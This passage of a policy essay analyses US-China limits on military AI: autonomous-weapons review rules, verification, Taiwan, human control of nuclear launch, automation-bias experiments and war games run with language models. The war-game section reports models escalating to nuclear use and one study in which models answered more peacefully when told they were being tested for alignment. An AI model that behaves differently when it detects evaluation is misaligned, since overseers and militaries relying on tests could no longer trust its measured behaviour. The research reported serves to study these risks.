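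The directive's review process is more demanding. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military fields them. They have to verify, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator for more input. An indiscriminate weapon that nobody could stop would fail this review. The United States and China could therefore probably agree to renounce such weapons, but the agreement would change their forces as little as the Lima statement did.

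One exemption from senior review covers weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship, aircraft or vehicle against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. It applies only if the weapon attacks equipment rather than people and an operator can intervene. Pentagon officials have made autonomy easiest to approve where *b* is high and *c* is comparatively low. Michael's laser over a base of sleeping soldiers seems to qualify, which weakens his argument that nobody can draw up workable exceptions in advance.

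The exemptions also fit the idea that officials weigh speed against the harm mistakes could cause. The Department of Defense excluded cyber weapons from the directive and allowed its deputy secretary to waive senior review in "cases of urgent military need". A Chinese negotiator would notice that the American safeguards are weakest in an emergency, when they would matter most. American law now requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver, but notifying Congress does not block the waiver.

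Trump's White House memorandum NSPM-11 allowed 90 days for updating the directive, and that period ended on 3 September 2026. By early December there was no public sign that the department had issued an update, so the latest known version is from January 2023. The law requires the department to tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days, so the committees may learn of a new text before the public does.

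Some analysts want the update to tighten the rules, and others want it to extend them. Just Security published a proposal to sharpen the definitions rather than overhaul the rules. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs many drones at once. A network could then be an autonomous weapon even if each of its drones only followed orders, and a limit that counted only drones would not cover it.

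### The difficulty of checking software

In the repeated game, a limit fails when cheating stays hidden for too long, and a crew could hide it by changing a drone's software settings. The Department of Defense expects some weapons to allow such a change. Its directive refers to weapons "with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes of operation", where a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

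Some of the department's safety measures would make inspection harder. Before fielding an autonomous weapon, officials must verify that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Fast reprogramming would also make it easier to remove a requirement for human approval. Designers must also protect weapons against tampering, and the mechanisms that stop enemy hackers may also block treaty inspectors.

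War can expose some of what peacetime inspection would miss. Forensic analysis of the drone that killed the three civilians in Zaporizhzhia showed that it had no link to a human operator and steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip. But Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that when drones fly through jamming behind enemy lines, nobody can verify what they saw or targeted, even after the strike. Wreckage may therefore show that a drone could act alone, but not why it attacked. This evidence also comes too late for arms control, because the cheating state has already used its advantage by then.

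Inspectors could look for indirect signs, such as the number of operators compared with the number of drones. If each attack takes three to six people, an army with 100,000 attack drones and 1,000 operators could hardly have someone select every target in a major battle. This comparison would give a warning rather than proof, because it would miss a small secret unit and better software may let one person supervise many more drones. Weapons could also keep sealed records of who approved each attack. The American directive already calls for technology that the department's own personnel can audit, but giving such records to China would reveal how American forces find their targets.

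Secrecy is an obstacle even inside the United States. DefenseScoop (2023) asked repeatedly over several months whether the Pentagon had approved any autonomous weapons under the directive, and officials declined to discuss specific systems. Congress has since required annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. The information needed for an exchange with China must therefore exist in some form, and whether to share even a summary of it is a political choice.

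Nuclear command is probably even harder to inspect than conventional weapons that use AI, but the two governments could accept that difficulty in Lima because neither expected to gain by cheating. They cannot assume that cheating would be pointless when a weapon might decide a war.

### Taiwan

Taiwan is the most likely cause of a war between the two countries, and it makes a limit on autonomous weapons harder to accept. A Chinese invasion fleet would have to cross a strait about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, and the first hours could matter a great deal. Defenders would want to attack many ships quickly, while the attackers would want to destroy missile launchers and drones on the island before they could be used. Each side would also try to jam the other's communications, and autonomy is most useful when forces must act quickly and can't rely on their communications.

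Lethal autonomy may also be less prone to error at sea than in most other places. Ramos rejects it in close ground combat but accepts that it may work in the open ocean and at high altitude, where less clutter confuses the sensors. The Taiwan Strait is only partly like that, because merchant ships and fishing boats use it heavily. The risk of mistakes would be far greater once troops landed and fought among civilians in Taiwan's cities.

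American planners have spent years preparing to fight a larger Chinese force. In 2023 the Pentagon began Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap drones to counter China's advantage in numbers. An Associated Press report by Bajak (2023), *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, drew attention to the programme's implications for weapons that kill without human approval. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group has since replaced Replicator.

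In the model, the prospect of a war over Taiwan makes a limit harder to sustain because it raises *b*, the advantage of a conventional weapon, and lowers δ, the weight a government puts on the next period. A government that expected war soon would care less about the rewards of future restraint. If *b* doubled from 5 to 10 while *c* stayed at 2, the δ needed to sustain a limit would rise from 0.43 to 0.67 with detection after one period, and from 0.84 to 0.92 with detection after five.

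However, a war over Taiwan would involve two nuclear powers, so an autonomous weapon that attacked the wrong ship or radar could escalate the fighting, possibly to nuclear war. Leaders who took that danger seriously would assign a higher *c* to weapons near the strait. Neither government has published its estimate of either quantity, and each may think that the other side will lose control.

Taiwan is also a political obstacle to arms-control talks. Beijing cited US arms sales to the island when it suspended the consultations, so a dispute with no direct connection to AI can prevent officials from even discussing how inspections might work.

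### Technical and political obstacles

Some of these obstacles would remain even if the two governments trusted each other. Crews cannot approve targets faster than they can think, operators cannot give permission to a drone whose communications are jammed, and software can be changed after an inspection. Engineers could reduce the last two problems with better communications and records that are difficult to falsify. They can do little about the speed of human thought, so missile defence is a poor place to begin.

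Other obstacles are matters of choice. Governments could agree on a definition, exchange information about their review procedures, or stop linking talks on AI to arms sales. The American goal of dominance is also a choice. Mutual restraint scores 0 in the game, but a superpower that expects to win may see it as a loss.

Verification faces both technical and political obstacles. Software is hard to check, and the US and Chinese militaries have not tried even modest exchanges that would reveal little, such as comparing how they test weapons. Better inspection technology would not help if governments refused to allow its use.

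### Conventional uses where accidents may cost more

The outcome of the game depends on whether *c* is greater than *b*, not on whether a weapon is nuclear. Some conventional uses, such as large strikes planned in advance, may therefore be closer to a nuclear launch than to missile defence. The attacker chooses when to begin, the targets often don't move, and a mistake may kill hundreds of people or widen the war. If *b* were 1 and *c* were 3, a state that automated alone would get −2, so both states would keep human approval without needing to inspect each other.

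The obvious objection is that people may not be able to check targets as fast as AI proposes them. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics raised this concern at a hearing in Washington in September 2026. If software proposes 1,000 targets and an officer needs five minutes to check each one, one person would need more than 83 hours, but twenty officers could finish in a little over four. A military can therefore keep human control of a planned strike by adding staff, whereas extra officers would not lengthen Michael's 90 seconds. Five minutes may also be too short to identify a school or a hospital, in which case the military would need still more people or a shorter list.

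Attacks in cities are another candidate for a limit. In Ramos's example, a child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers judge which from the child's behaviour and the context. He argues that this is a problem of judgement that more data and computing power will not solve. Others, including the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, treat such gaps as temporary. Ramos's claim about what AI can never do is hard to prove, and further progress may show it to be wrong. But a limit would need only the weaker claim that, for now, the mistakes do more harm than the time saved is worth.

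A state has less reason to keep human control of a weapon when others bear most of the harm from its accidents. If an autonomous weapon kills civilians in a foreign city, the state that launched it may lose some support and suffer little else. It would have a much stronger reason to keep human control of strikes near its own troops, or near an enemy's nuclear forces, where a mistake could bring retaliation. For large strikes, the decision also depends on how much each military values speed. A commander who wants to hit thousands of targets in the first day, before the enemy can move them, may decide that the speed gained by skipping human approval outweighs the risk of accidents. Inspectors would then have to verify any promise to wait for that approval.

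## What human control of a nuclear decision leaves open

The Lima statement covers only the final choice to use nuclear weapons, so software can carry out most of the steps leading up to that choice. The statement also does nothing to stop a leader from concluding, after a conventional attack, that a nuclear war has begun.

### From detection to launch

The United States has published more than China about how its nuclear command works. US early-warning satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and ground-based radars track the missile later in its flight. The Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) covers both and discusses the prospects for adding AI.

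Officers then have to judge whether the signals show a real attack. According to the Congressional Research Service, missile threat assessment is one of the missions of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs American nuclear forces. Its commander is also the president's principal adviser on nuclear deterrence, as Senator Jack Reed noted at a hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2025). Software used in this command could therefore affect both the warning and the advice the president receives.

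If the president chooses to use nuclear weapons, he proves his identity with a code. Officers send an encrypted order, and the crews check that it is valid before they launch.

| Step | What people do | Where AI could enter | Does the Lima wording apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Operators watch for missile launches | Filtering out noise and spotting launches | No |
| Warning assessment | Officers judge whether an attack is real | Comparing sensors and estimating the odds | No |
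| Advice | Commanders explain the possible responses | Drafting, ranking or leaving out options | No |
| Choice | The leader decides whether to use nuclear weapons | Making the choice | Yes |
| Authentication | The leader proves who is giving the order | Checking identity and spotting forgeries | Not directly |
| Transmission | Officers send the order to the crews | Finding routes around damaged links | No |
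| Launch | Crews check the order and fire | Firing automatically on a valid order | Only if no person gave the order |

The hardest case to classify is a system that a leader switches on in advance and that launches by itself if it detects an attack. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* explains that a leader might want such a system to make a threat of retaliation more credible, because the leader can no longer back down once a computer has launch authority. A government with such a system could argue that a human made the decision to use nuclear weapons by switching it on. That argument fails under the working definition of human control, because the person who switched the system on knew nothing about the attack that would set it off. But neither government has adopted that definition.

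### How software can shape a leader's choice

Suppose satellites detect what look like missile launches, with warheads due to land in 30 minutes. Software compares the sensor data and reports a 91 per cent chance that the attack is real. Officers confer and reach the leader at minute 10. The software has calculated that the country's own missiles must launch by minute 18 to escape destruction, so the leader has eight minutes to decide. The software has also ranked forty prepared responses and displays the top three, none of which is to wait, and the leader picks the second.

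A country keeps the Lima commitment as long as a human makes the decision to use nuclear weapons, even if software supplied the probability, the deadline and the list of options, and the leader had little chance to question any of them.

The 91 per cent figure depends on an assumption about how likely an attack is on any given day, which the leader may never see. Suppose the software raises the alarm in 99 per cent of real attacks and on one peaceful day in 1,000. If it uses a daily attack probability of 1 in 100 because of the crisis, then 100,000 such days would produce 990 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so 91 per cent of alarms would be correct. If it uses a probability of 1 in 100,000 instead, the same period would produce roughly one correct alarm and 100 false ones, so only about 1 per cent would be correct.

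The sensors detected the same thing in both cases, but the judgement of how likely the enemy was to attack differed. That judgement is political, and a leader might want to make it personally. The deadline also depends on a judgement, because a leader with missile submarines at sea could wait past minute 18 to see whether any warheads landed.

An aide who understood these assumptions could challenge them if they had time. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that human judgement may become procedural when machines make recommendations faster than people can question them.

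### Experiments on trust in machine advice

The danger in this example is greater if people tend to accept the machine's advice. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice, either by following a wrong recommendation or by failing to act because the machine gave no alarm. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is good.

An early experiment, from the GPT-4 period, tested decisions similar to nuclear ones. In the undergraduate thesis *AI-nuclear integration*, Tao put 113 people through five simulated crises between the United States and North Korea. They had 1 minute and 45 seconds to read each scenario, including 25 warning indicators, and decide whether to strike first. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI system. In the final scenario, the indicators looked fairly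 calm, but the supposed AI assessment put the chance of attack at 67 per cent and recommended a strike.

Among people whose AI had been reliable until then, 31.4 per cent launched, compared with 8.8 per cent of those without AI advice. The rate was 9.1 per cent among people who had earlier seen the AI make an obvious mistake, so one visible failure was enough to make them about as cautious as people without AI advice.

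The groups were small, and the gap between the first two was only eight or nine people. Most participants had no relevant expertise. Tao also did not test the same advice from a human expert, so participants may have deferred because the advice was confident rather than because it came from a machine.

Military training may reduce the bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 young members of the public who had attended university. Each participant had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

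In the easier rounds with an AI adviser, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice far more often, in about 44 and 45 per cent of trials respectively. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, but this barely affected the public.

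Experienced personnel may be even warier of AI. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, used a replica of a real AI targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike might cause heavy collateral damage, according to the abstract that the security specialist Bruce Schneier reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (2026). Features that explained the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion.

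It is hard to say which of these results would carry over to a nuclear crisis. West Point cadets could compare the aircraft with a picture, but a president could not visually check for incoming missiles. A warning system might also have been right for years, and Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. But the Israeli personnel became more sceptical as the potential harm grew, and a nuclear launch would cause far more harm than any of the strikes they considered.

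Individual psychology may also matter less than the rules people work under. Kahn and colleagues point out that standard procedures could require staff to trust an AI system more than its accuracy warrants. Even an officer with no automation bias would then pass on the system's mistake by following those procedures.

### War games played by language models

The software advising a leader might include a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, so researchers have put such models in charge of imaginary countries. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises a 2024 experiment in which five models ran simulations of eight countries choosing among 27 actions over 14 days. All five were prone to sudden escalation, in some cases to nuclear use.

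In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate test with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games. On each turn, both players chose from a list of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice. Models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. They reached all-out nuclear war three times, but in two of those cases the game had randomly escalated a less extreme choice to simulate an accident. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the list.

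The game's rules help explain these results. Whichever side escalated further on a turn gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. Nuclear combat damaged both sides' forces, but a model that conceded while its rival escalated would lose territory. A real leader, by contrast, might give up territory to save a city.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference. Even so, the result suggests that an eight-minute deadline could change what a model recommends, as well as limiting the time a person has to consider the recommendation.

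A much larger study found more restraint. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend actions in 151 expert-written scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers. The models recommended nuclear threats more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers.

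GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the choice of models does not fully explain the contrast. Some of it arises because Payne counted whole games, which lasted about 16 turns on average, while the other study counted single answers. If each of two players had a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on every turn, about 48 per cent of such games would involve nuclear use. That is half of Payne's figure, and the reward for escalation probably accounts for much of the rest. A low rate on a single question is therefore not very reassuring if a government intends to consult a model repeatedly during a long crisis.

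Jensen and colleagues also put every question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some answers and something milder in others. The options a leader sees could therefore depend on which of several answers to the same question an aide passes on. The advice also varied by country, with models recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, although some of that difference may reflect the two countries' actual policies.

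Small changes in wording can also have large effects on how a model responds. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several of the nine models refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine complied when the researchers presented the strike as a move in an academic game. Only one side in that game had nuclear weapons, and launching them was always the winning move.

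Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when he added a sentence saying that he was testing the models' alignment with human values. A military that tested a model before using it could easily end up measuring how the model behaves when it detects a test, which may differ from how it behaves in use.

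These simulations can reveal weaknesses, such as sensitivity to deadlines or contradictory advice. They cannot show how often a real crisis would end in nuclear war, because a real leader has human advisers and a government would probably give its software different instructions, data and safeguards. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models', so their study cannot show whether people would have done better. In Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em*, the nuclear expert Tong Zhao said that major powers already use AI in war games, but that it is uncertain how far they use it in actual military decisions. Payne told Axios (2026) that no one was giving a chatbot "the keys to missile silos", but that models were already advising human strategists.

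War games with human players have similar limits, yet they have influenced policy. In 1983 an American game called Proud Prophet ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. The game contributed to a shift in US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation, according to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025).

### The case for AI in warning and communications

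Keeping AI out of nuclear command altogether would carry its own risks, because at least two uses of it could strengthen human control. During the Cold War, early-warning systems gave false alarms of attack several times. AI software that compared satellite and radar data could expose such errors sooner, as some Chinese specialists also hope. AI could also find a working route for communications when an attack had damaged the usual links. A leader confident of staying in touch with submarines and missile crews would feel less pressure to give an early order.

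People can also overrule a machine that is right. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

In the earlier example, suppose that better software cut false alarms to a tenth. The 100,000 days of crisis would then produce about 10 false alarms instead of 99, and an alarm would be correct 99 per cent of the time. This would make the system much safer, but officers who almost never saw a false alarm would have less practice at doubting the machine and might be more likely to miss the rare mistake. Tao's experiment suggests that staging failures during training could help.

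*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) argues that governments should go further and either ban or tightly limit AI advice on nuclear strategy. Such a rule may be hard to apply if AI is still allowed in warning systems, because a warning that an attack is 91 per cent likely already pushes the leader towards a response.

The US military intends to use AI widely while keeping people in charge. Admiral Richard Correll, the commander of STRATCOM, said the first nation to harness AI responsibly for sensing, analysis, planning, logistics and command and control would have a "profound, possibly existential advantage", according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. He added that AI development should preserve human judgement and reduce the risk of miscalculation. He described broad functions rather than naming nuclear systems, so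 it is unclear from his remarks which steps of a nuclear decision already involve AI.

The Pentagon will soon have an opportunity to add AI to nuclear command, control and communications. It is modernising those systems at the same time as its missiles, submarines and bombers, Salem (2026) reported in *STRATCOM* from US Strategic Command's annual symposium in August. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a report for the Federation of American Scientists, is about the place of AI in that effort.

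American use of AI in conventional war is much easier to document. The Maven Smart System combines data from many sources to help identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, an Army corps used it before 2026 to do with twenty people what a targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq did with more than two thousand. In the war against Iran, the military reportedly used it to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that such systems let a military find and attack lawful targets faster and on a larger scale. Some of those targets may be part of an enemy's nuclear forces.

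### Conventional attacks that look nuclear

Many military systems serve both conventional and nuclear purposes. A radar may guide air defences and also warn of nuclear missiles, a satellite may carry both conventional and nuclear orders, and a missile unit may have both kinds of warhead. CSIS's *Surveillance, Situational Awareness, and Warning at the Conventional-Strategic Interface* argues that such overlaps have eroded the barriers between conventional and nuclear war. The Global Challenges Foundation considers this mixing of missions arguably more worrying than AI in nuclear command, which has received more attention.

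Suppose that during a war over Taiwan the United States sends autonomous drones to destroy air-defence radars on the Chinese coast. The drones recognise radars by their signals, and one disables a radar that also gives warning of nuclear missiles. Chinese leaders, having lost part of their warning network, might conclude that the United States was preparing a nuclear strike. Even if they believed the attack was conventional, they might fear that they would soon be unable to detect or answer a nuclear one, and feel pressure to act while they still could.

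Both governments would have kept their Lima commitment up to this point, and a person in Beijing would still make the decision. But that person would have less information and believe there was less time, and human control requires enough of both.

A pilot could bomb the same radar with the same result, but autonomy adds to the danger because no one may have chosen that radar or know straight away that a drone has hit it. If Washington had not yet discovered the attack, an American official could not explain it on the hotline. Large numbers of drones could also hit many such sites within minutes, and strikes that resulted from separate software decisions might look planned. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) uses the term "nightmare scenario" for accidental escalation by a machine that picks and attacks a target without human oversight.

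Decision support creates a similar problem even when people approve every strike. SIPRI (2025) examines how nuclear escalation could result from decision support and from autonomy in weapons with counterforce potential, which could destroy an enemy's nuclear forces. An officer who approves hundreds of targets a day may not notice that twelve of the sites the software proposed belong to the same nuclear warning network.

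### Whether targeting rules would be enough

Supporters of limits on conventional military AI can therefore argue, even to people who do not favor such limits in general, that keeping the nuclear promise requires some of them. If governments want a person to have the information and time to make a nuclear decision, they also have to protect the systems that provide both. A promise that covers only the final choice would still allow an autonomous weapon to destroy those systems.

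A sceptic can reply that the problem lies in what is attacked rather than in the weapon's autonomy. Militaries already keep lists of places their forces must not attack, such as hospitals. They could add early-warning radars, nuclear command posts and certain satellites, and program drones to avoid them. Software might follow such a list more reliably than an exhausted pilot. The United States could do this through its own targeting rules, without an agreement with China and without requiring a person to approve other strikes.

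This reply works well for large, fixed sites whose purpose is known. It works less well for mobile missile launchers, which have no permanent location to list. A drone might have to distinguish a nuclear launcher from a conventional one by appearance, and the two may look identical. The obvious safeguard is to require human approval before the drone attacks any launcher of that type. This is both a targeting rule and a human-control limit on a conventional weapon, so both sides would recommend it. If jamming blocked the request for approval, the drone would not be allowed to attack.

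Private rules also cannot reassure an enemy who does not know about them. If Beijing had no reason to think that American drones would avoid its warning radars, it might treat the first damaged radar as the start of a larger attack. A shared rule could make an accident easier to recognise, if each side believed the other was trying to follow the rule. Space may be a good place to begin. HCSS's *Deterring or Spiralling* (2025), a Dutch study of European and Chinese thinking, finds mutual concern about new military technologies and warns that interfering with early-warning or nuclear command satellites risks serious miscalculation.

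The argument therefore supports only limits on attacks against nuclear warning, command and missile forces. It does not justify requiring human approval before a drone attacks a tank far from any of them. Even these narrow limits would have a military drawback, because mobile launchers that might carry nuclear warheads could also be firing conventional missiles at American bases and ships, and commanders would want to destroy them quickly.

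The two governments would also have to decide how to describe the protected targets. A precise list would help each military avoid them, but a rival could use it to choose which radars and launchers to destroy in a deliberate first strike. A general rule, such as a ban on autonomous attacks on any missile launcher, would reveal much less, but it would also protect many conventional weapons.

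## Whether the nuclear statement led to wider limits

Two years after Lima, the United States and China had published no joint commitment to human control of conventional weapons. They came closest in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 when, by an American account, Trump and Xi agreed that people should be involved in military decisions that use AI. China's readout does not record that agreement. Sullivan had hoped the two countries would build on the nuclear principle. The reported Shenzhen agreement would show that they had done so only if the Lima commitment still held and had helped lead to it.

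### How the commitment fared

Congress put part of the American position into law five weeks after Lima. The National Defense Authorization Act for 2025, which Biden signed on 23 December 2024, says that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Under this principle, a person must act for a launch to go ahead, and a lack of objection is not enough. The law also says that AI should not compromise the checks that confirm an order is genuine. The Lima statement does not cover these checks or how a president's decision is carried out.

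This provision outlasted NSM-25, which Trump rescinded in June 2026, because a president cannot repeal a statute by memorandum. But it only states policy, and it does not depend on what China does. It is better evidence of what Americans already believed about nuclear launch than of what the Lima statement achieved.

The Trump administration has been less explicit. The public text of its memorandum, NSPM-11, does not mention nuclear weapons, and Admiral Correll's remarks about preserving human judgement were not a promise to China. The CNAS analysts had urged Trump and Xi to reaffirm the Lima sentence, but it does not appear in China's list of outcomes from their September summit, in China's readout from Shenzhen or in the declaration the two men issued there with Vladimir Putin. Neither government appears to have disowned it. A political commitment can remain in place without being repeated,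 but it becomes a less reliable guide to what current leaders intend.

There is also no public sign that Russia has made the same promise, or that the five recognised nuclear powers have made it together. The United States approached the other four in early 2026. Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw said Washington had given them detailed proposals for first steps on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing (Davenport, 2026, *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*). He did not name AI among the subjects, and diplomats told Davenport they could not confirm that Washington had delivered a written proposal.

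### The United Nations and A Coruña

After Lima, the United States moved away from limits on military AI in wider forums. In November 2025 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it, but China did not. The United States had supported a similar resolution a year earlier.

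The committee also approved a resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command, control and communications, by 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it. The American vote shows that the agreement in Lima did little to help a broader text on the same subject. Washington may still have supported human control of nuclear use, because a government can accept a principle and dislike the text or the forum, as China may have done in Seoul.

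At the February 2026 summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the declaration, but the United States and China did not. In 2024, the United States had endorsed the Seoul blueprint and China had declined to, so the two countries' positions moved closer only because the United States stepped back.

This is awkward for both sides of the dispute. People who saw Lima as a first step would have expected at least one of the two governments to accept further limits afterwards. People who make the race argument would have expected China to block progress, but the change was on the American side.

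### Beijing in May

Trump and Xi planned up to four meetings in 2026. At the first, in Beijing on 14 and 15 May, Trump raised what he called "denuclearization". He told reporters on the flight home that he had received "a very positive response", but added that he did not want to say anybody had committed to anything. Davenport reported that Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi's statement on the visit did not mention nuclear arms control.

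The two governments agreed on the phrase "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", and both used it in their accounts. In arms control, strategic stability usually means that neither side has a reason to strike first. Here it covered politics and trade as much as weapons, so agreement on the phrase did not mean that China had resumed the arms-control consultations it suspended in 2024.

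The leaders also discussed AI guardrails in May but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026).

The American and Chinese accounts of the Beijing meeting differed in ways that help in judging Shenzhen. The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon and had confirmed a shared goal of denuclearizing North Korea. Chinese statements at the time affirmed neither. By September, China's list of outcomes included an understanding that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons, but it did not include North Korea. So when Beijing leaves out something Washington has announced, it may be delaying, softening the wording or declining to agree, and readers cannot tell which from the first readout.

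### Washington in September

Xi's state visit to Washington produced the first new arrangements for discussing AI since the 2024 Geneva talks. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", whose next exchange is due in November, and a bilateral channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called these the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue and a channel for SI incidents.

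According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Xinhua's English list, published the following day, used "AI" throughout. The label is not a substantive issue, but an American claim of agreement again went further than the Chinese text.

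The incident channel could help with weapons incidents, such as a mistaken drone attack on a warning radar. But Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. An escaped AI model, a cyberattack and a stray drone would require different officials, and only the drone would clearly involve the armed forces. The channel also helps only after something has gone wrong, and does not require a person to approve an attack beforehand.

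Xinhua said that, separately from the AI dialogue, the two militaries had agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The memorandum would address the problem Kimmel described, in which the Chinese military did not connect an urgent American call, but only if Chinese officers answered under the new arrangement. The published summary of the memorandum does not mention AI.

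In Washington, Xi said that AI "must be kept under human control" and that China and the United States should jointly prevent its misuse, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). He said this between calls for more cooperation on AI and for developing the technology for good, and did not mention weapons in that passage.

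The timing suggests that these steps had more to do with worries about advanced AI in general than with the nuclear statement. Anthropic and OpenAI had both announced that month that they were slowing AI development, and their leaders were talking openly about catastrophe. Analysts told ABC News that out-of-control AI in theory threatened both countries, but that military and economic competition made substantial cooperation unlikely soon. "Both sides have an interest in avoiding a catastrophe," Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), but both had also said AI was valuable for global competition.

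CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) reported that the visit launched the AI dialogue but left Taiwan and technological competition unresolved. The summit set no limits, but it gave officials a forum for discussing them.

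### Two accounts of Shenzhen

The claim that the two leaders went further in Shenzhen comes from Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, who had worked on the incident channel before the September summit and travelled to Shenzhen for the November one. On 20 November he told CNBC that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as Lawder and Chiacu reported. He presented this as an agreement between Trump and Xi and one of the trip's main achievements.

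In China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This principle is broader than Bessent's, since it applies to all AI, but it contains no rule about military action. Xinhua reports it as Xi's opinion of what the two countries should do, while it uses the word "agreed" for a plan to map out further work on the relationship.

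| Text | Subject | What it calls for | Who put it on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Human control | Both governments, in matching words |
| Bessent on Shenzhen, 2026 | "Major military actions" | Human involvement, and no autonomy for SI | One American official, on television |
| China's readout of Shenzhen, 2026 | AI in general | AI always under human control | Chinese state media, as Xi's own remark |
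| China–Russia–US declaration, 2026 | Nuclear war and nuclear risks | A dialogue, with no mention of AI | All three leaders, in one text |

Bessent's version covers more military decisions than the Lima statement but is much less well documented. In 2024, two official readouts contained the same thirteen words. The record for Shenzhen is a cabinet member's recollection a day later, and his wording varied enough that he could have been describing three different rules. Bessent first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then limited the ban on autonomy to major actions, and finally said that no major operation "should be launched without a human being involved".

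The White House has not clarified which one he meant. The text it published from Shenzhen, *ICYMI* (2026), promotes a Fox News interview with Trump that covered super intelligence among other subjects, and is not a readout of the talks with Xi. Trump was vaguer than Bessent. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), he told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least minimum guardrails for SI but had not discussed what that meant.

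Chinese officials had chances to confirm the understanding. On 26 November a reporter cited the Shenzhen meeting and asked whether China would welcome a visit by the American defence secretary. According to the transcript from China's Ministry of National Defence (2026), the ministry's spokesperson, Senior Colonel Chen Xi, replied that the two militaries were in regular contact and that China was willing to carry out the presidents' "important consensus". In that answer, Chen did not mention AI or say what the consensus contained. By early December there was still no public sign of Chinese confirmation.

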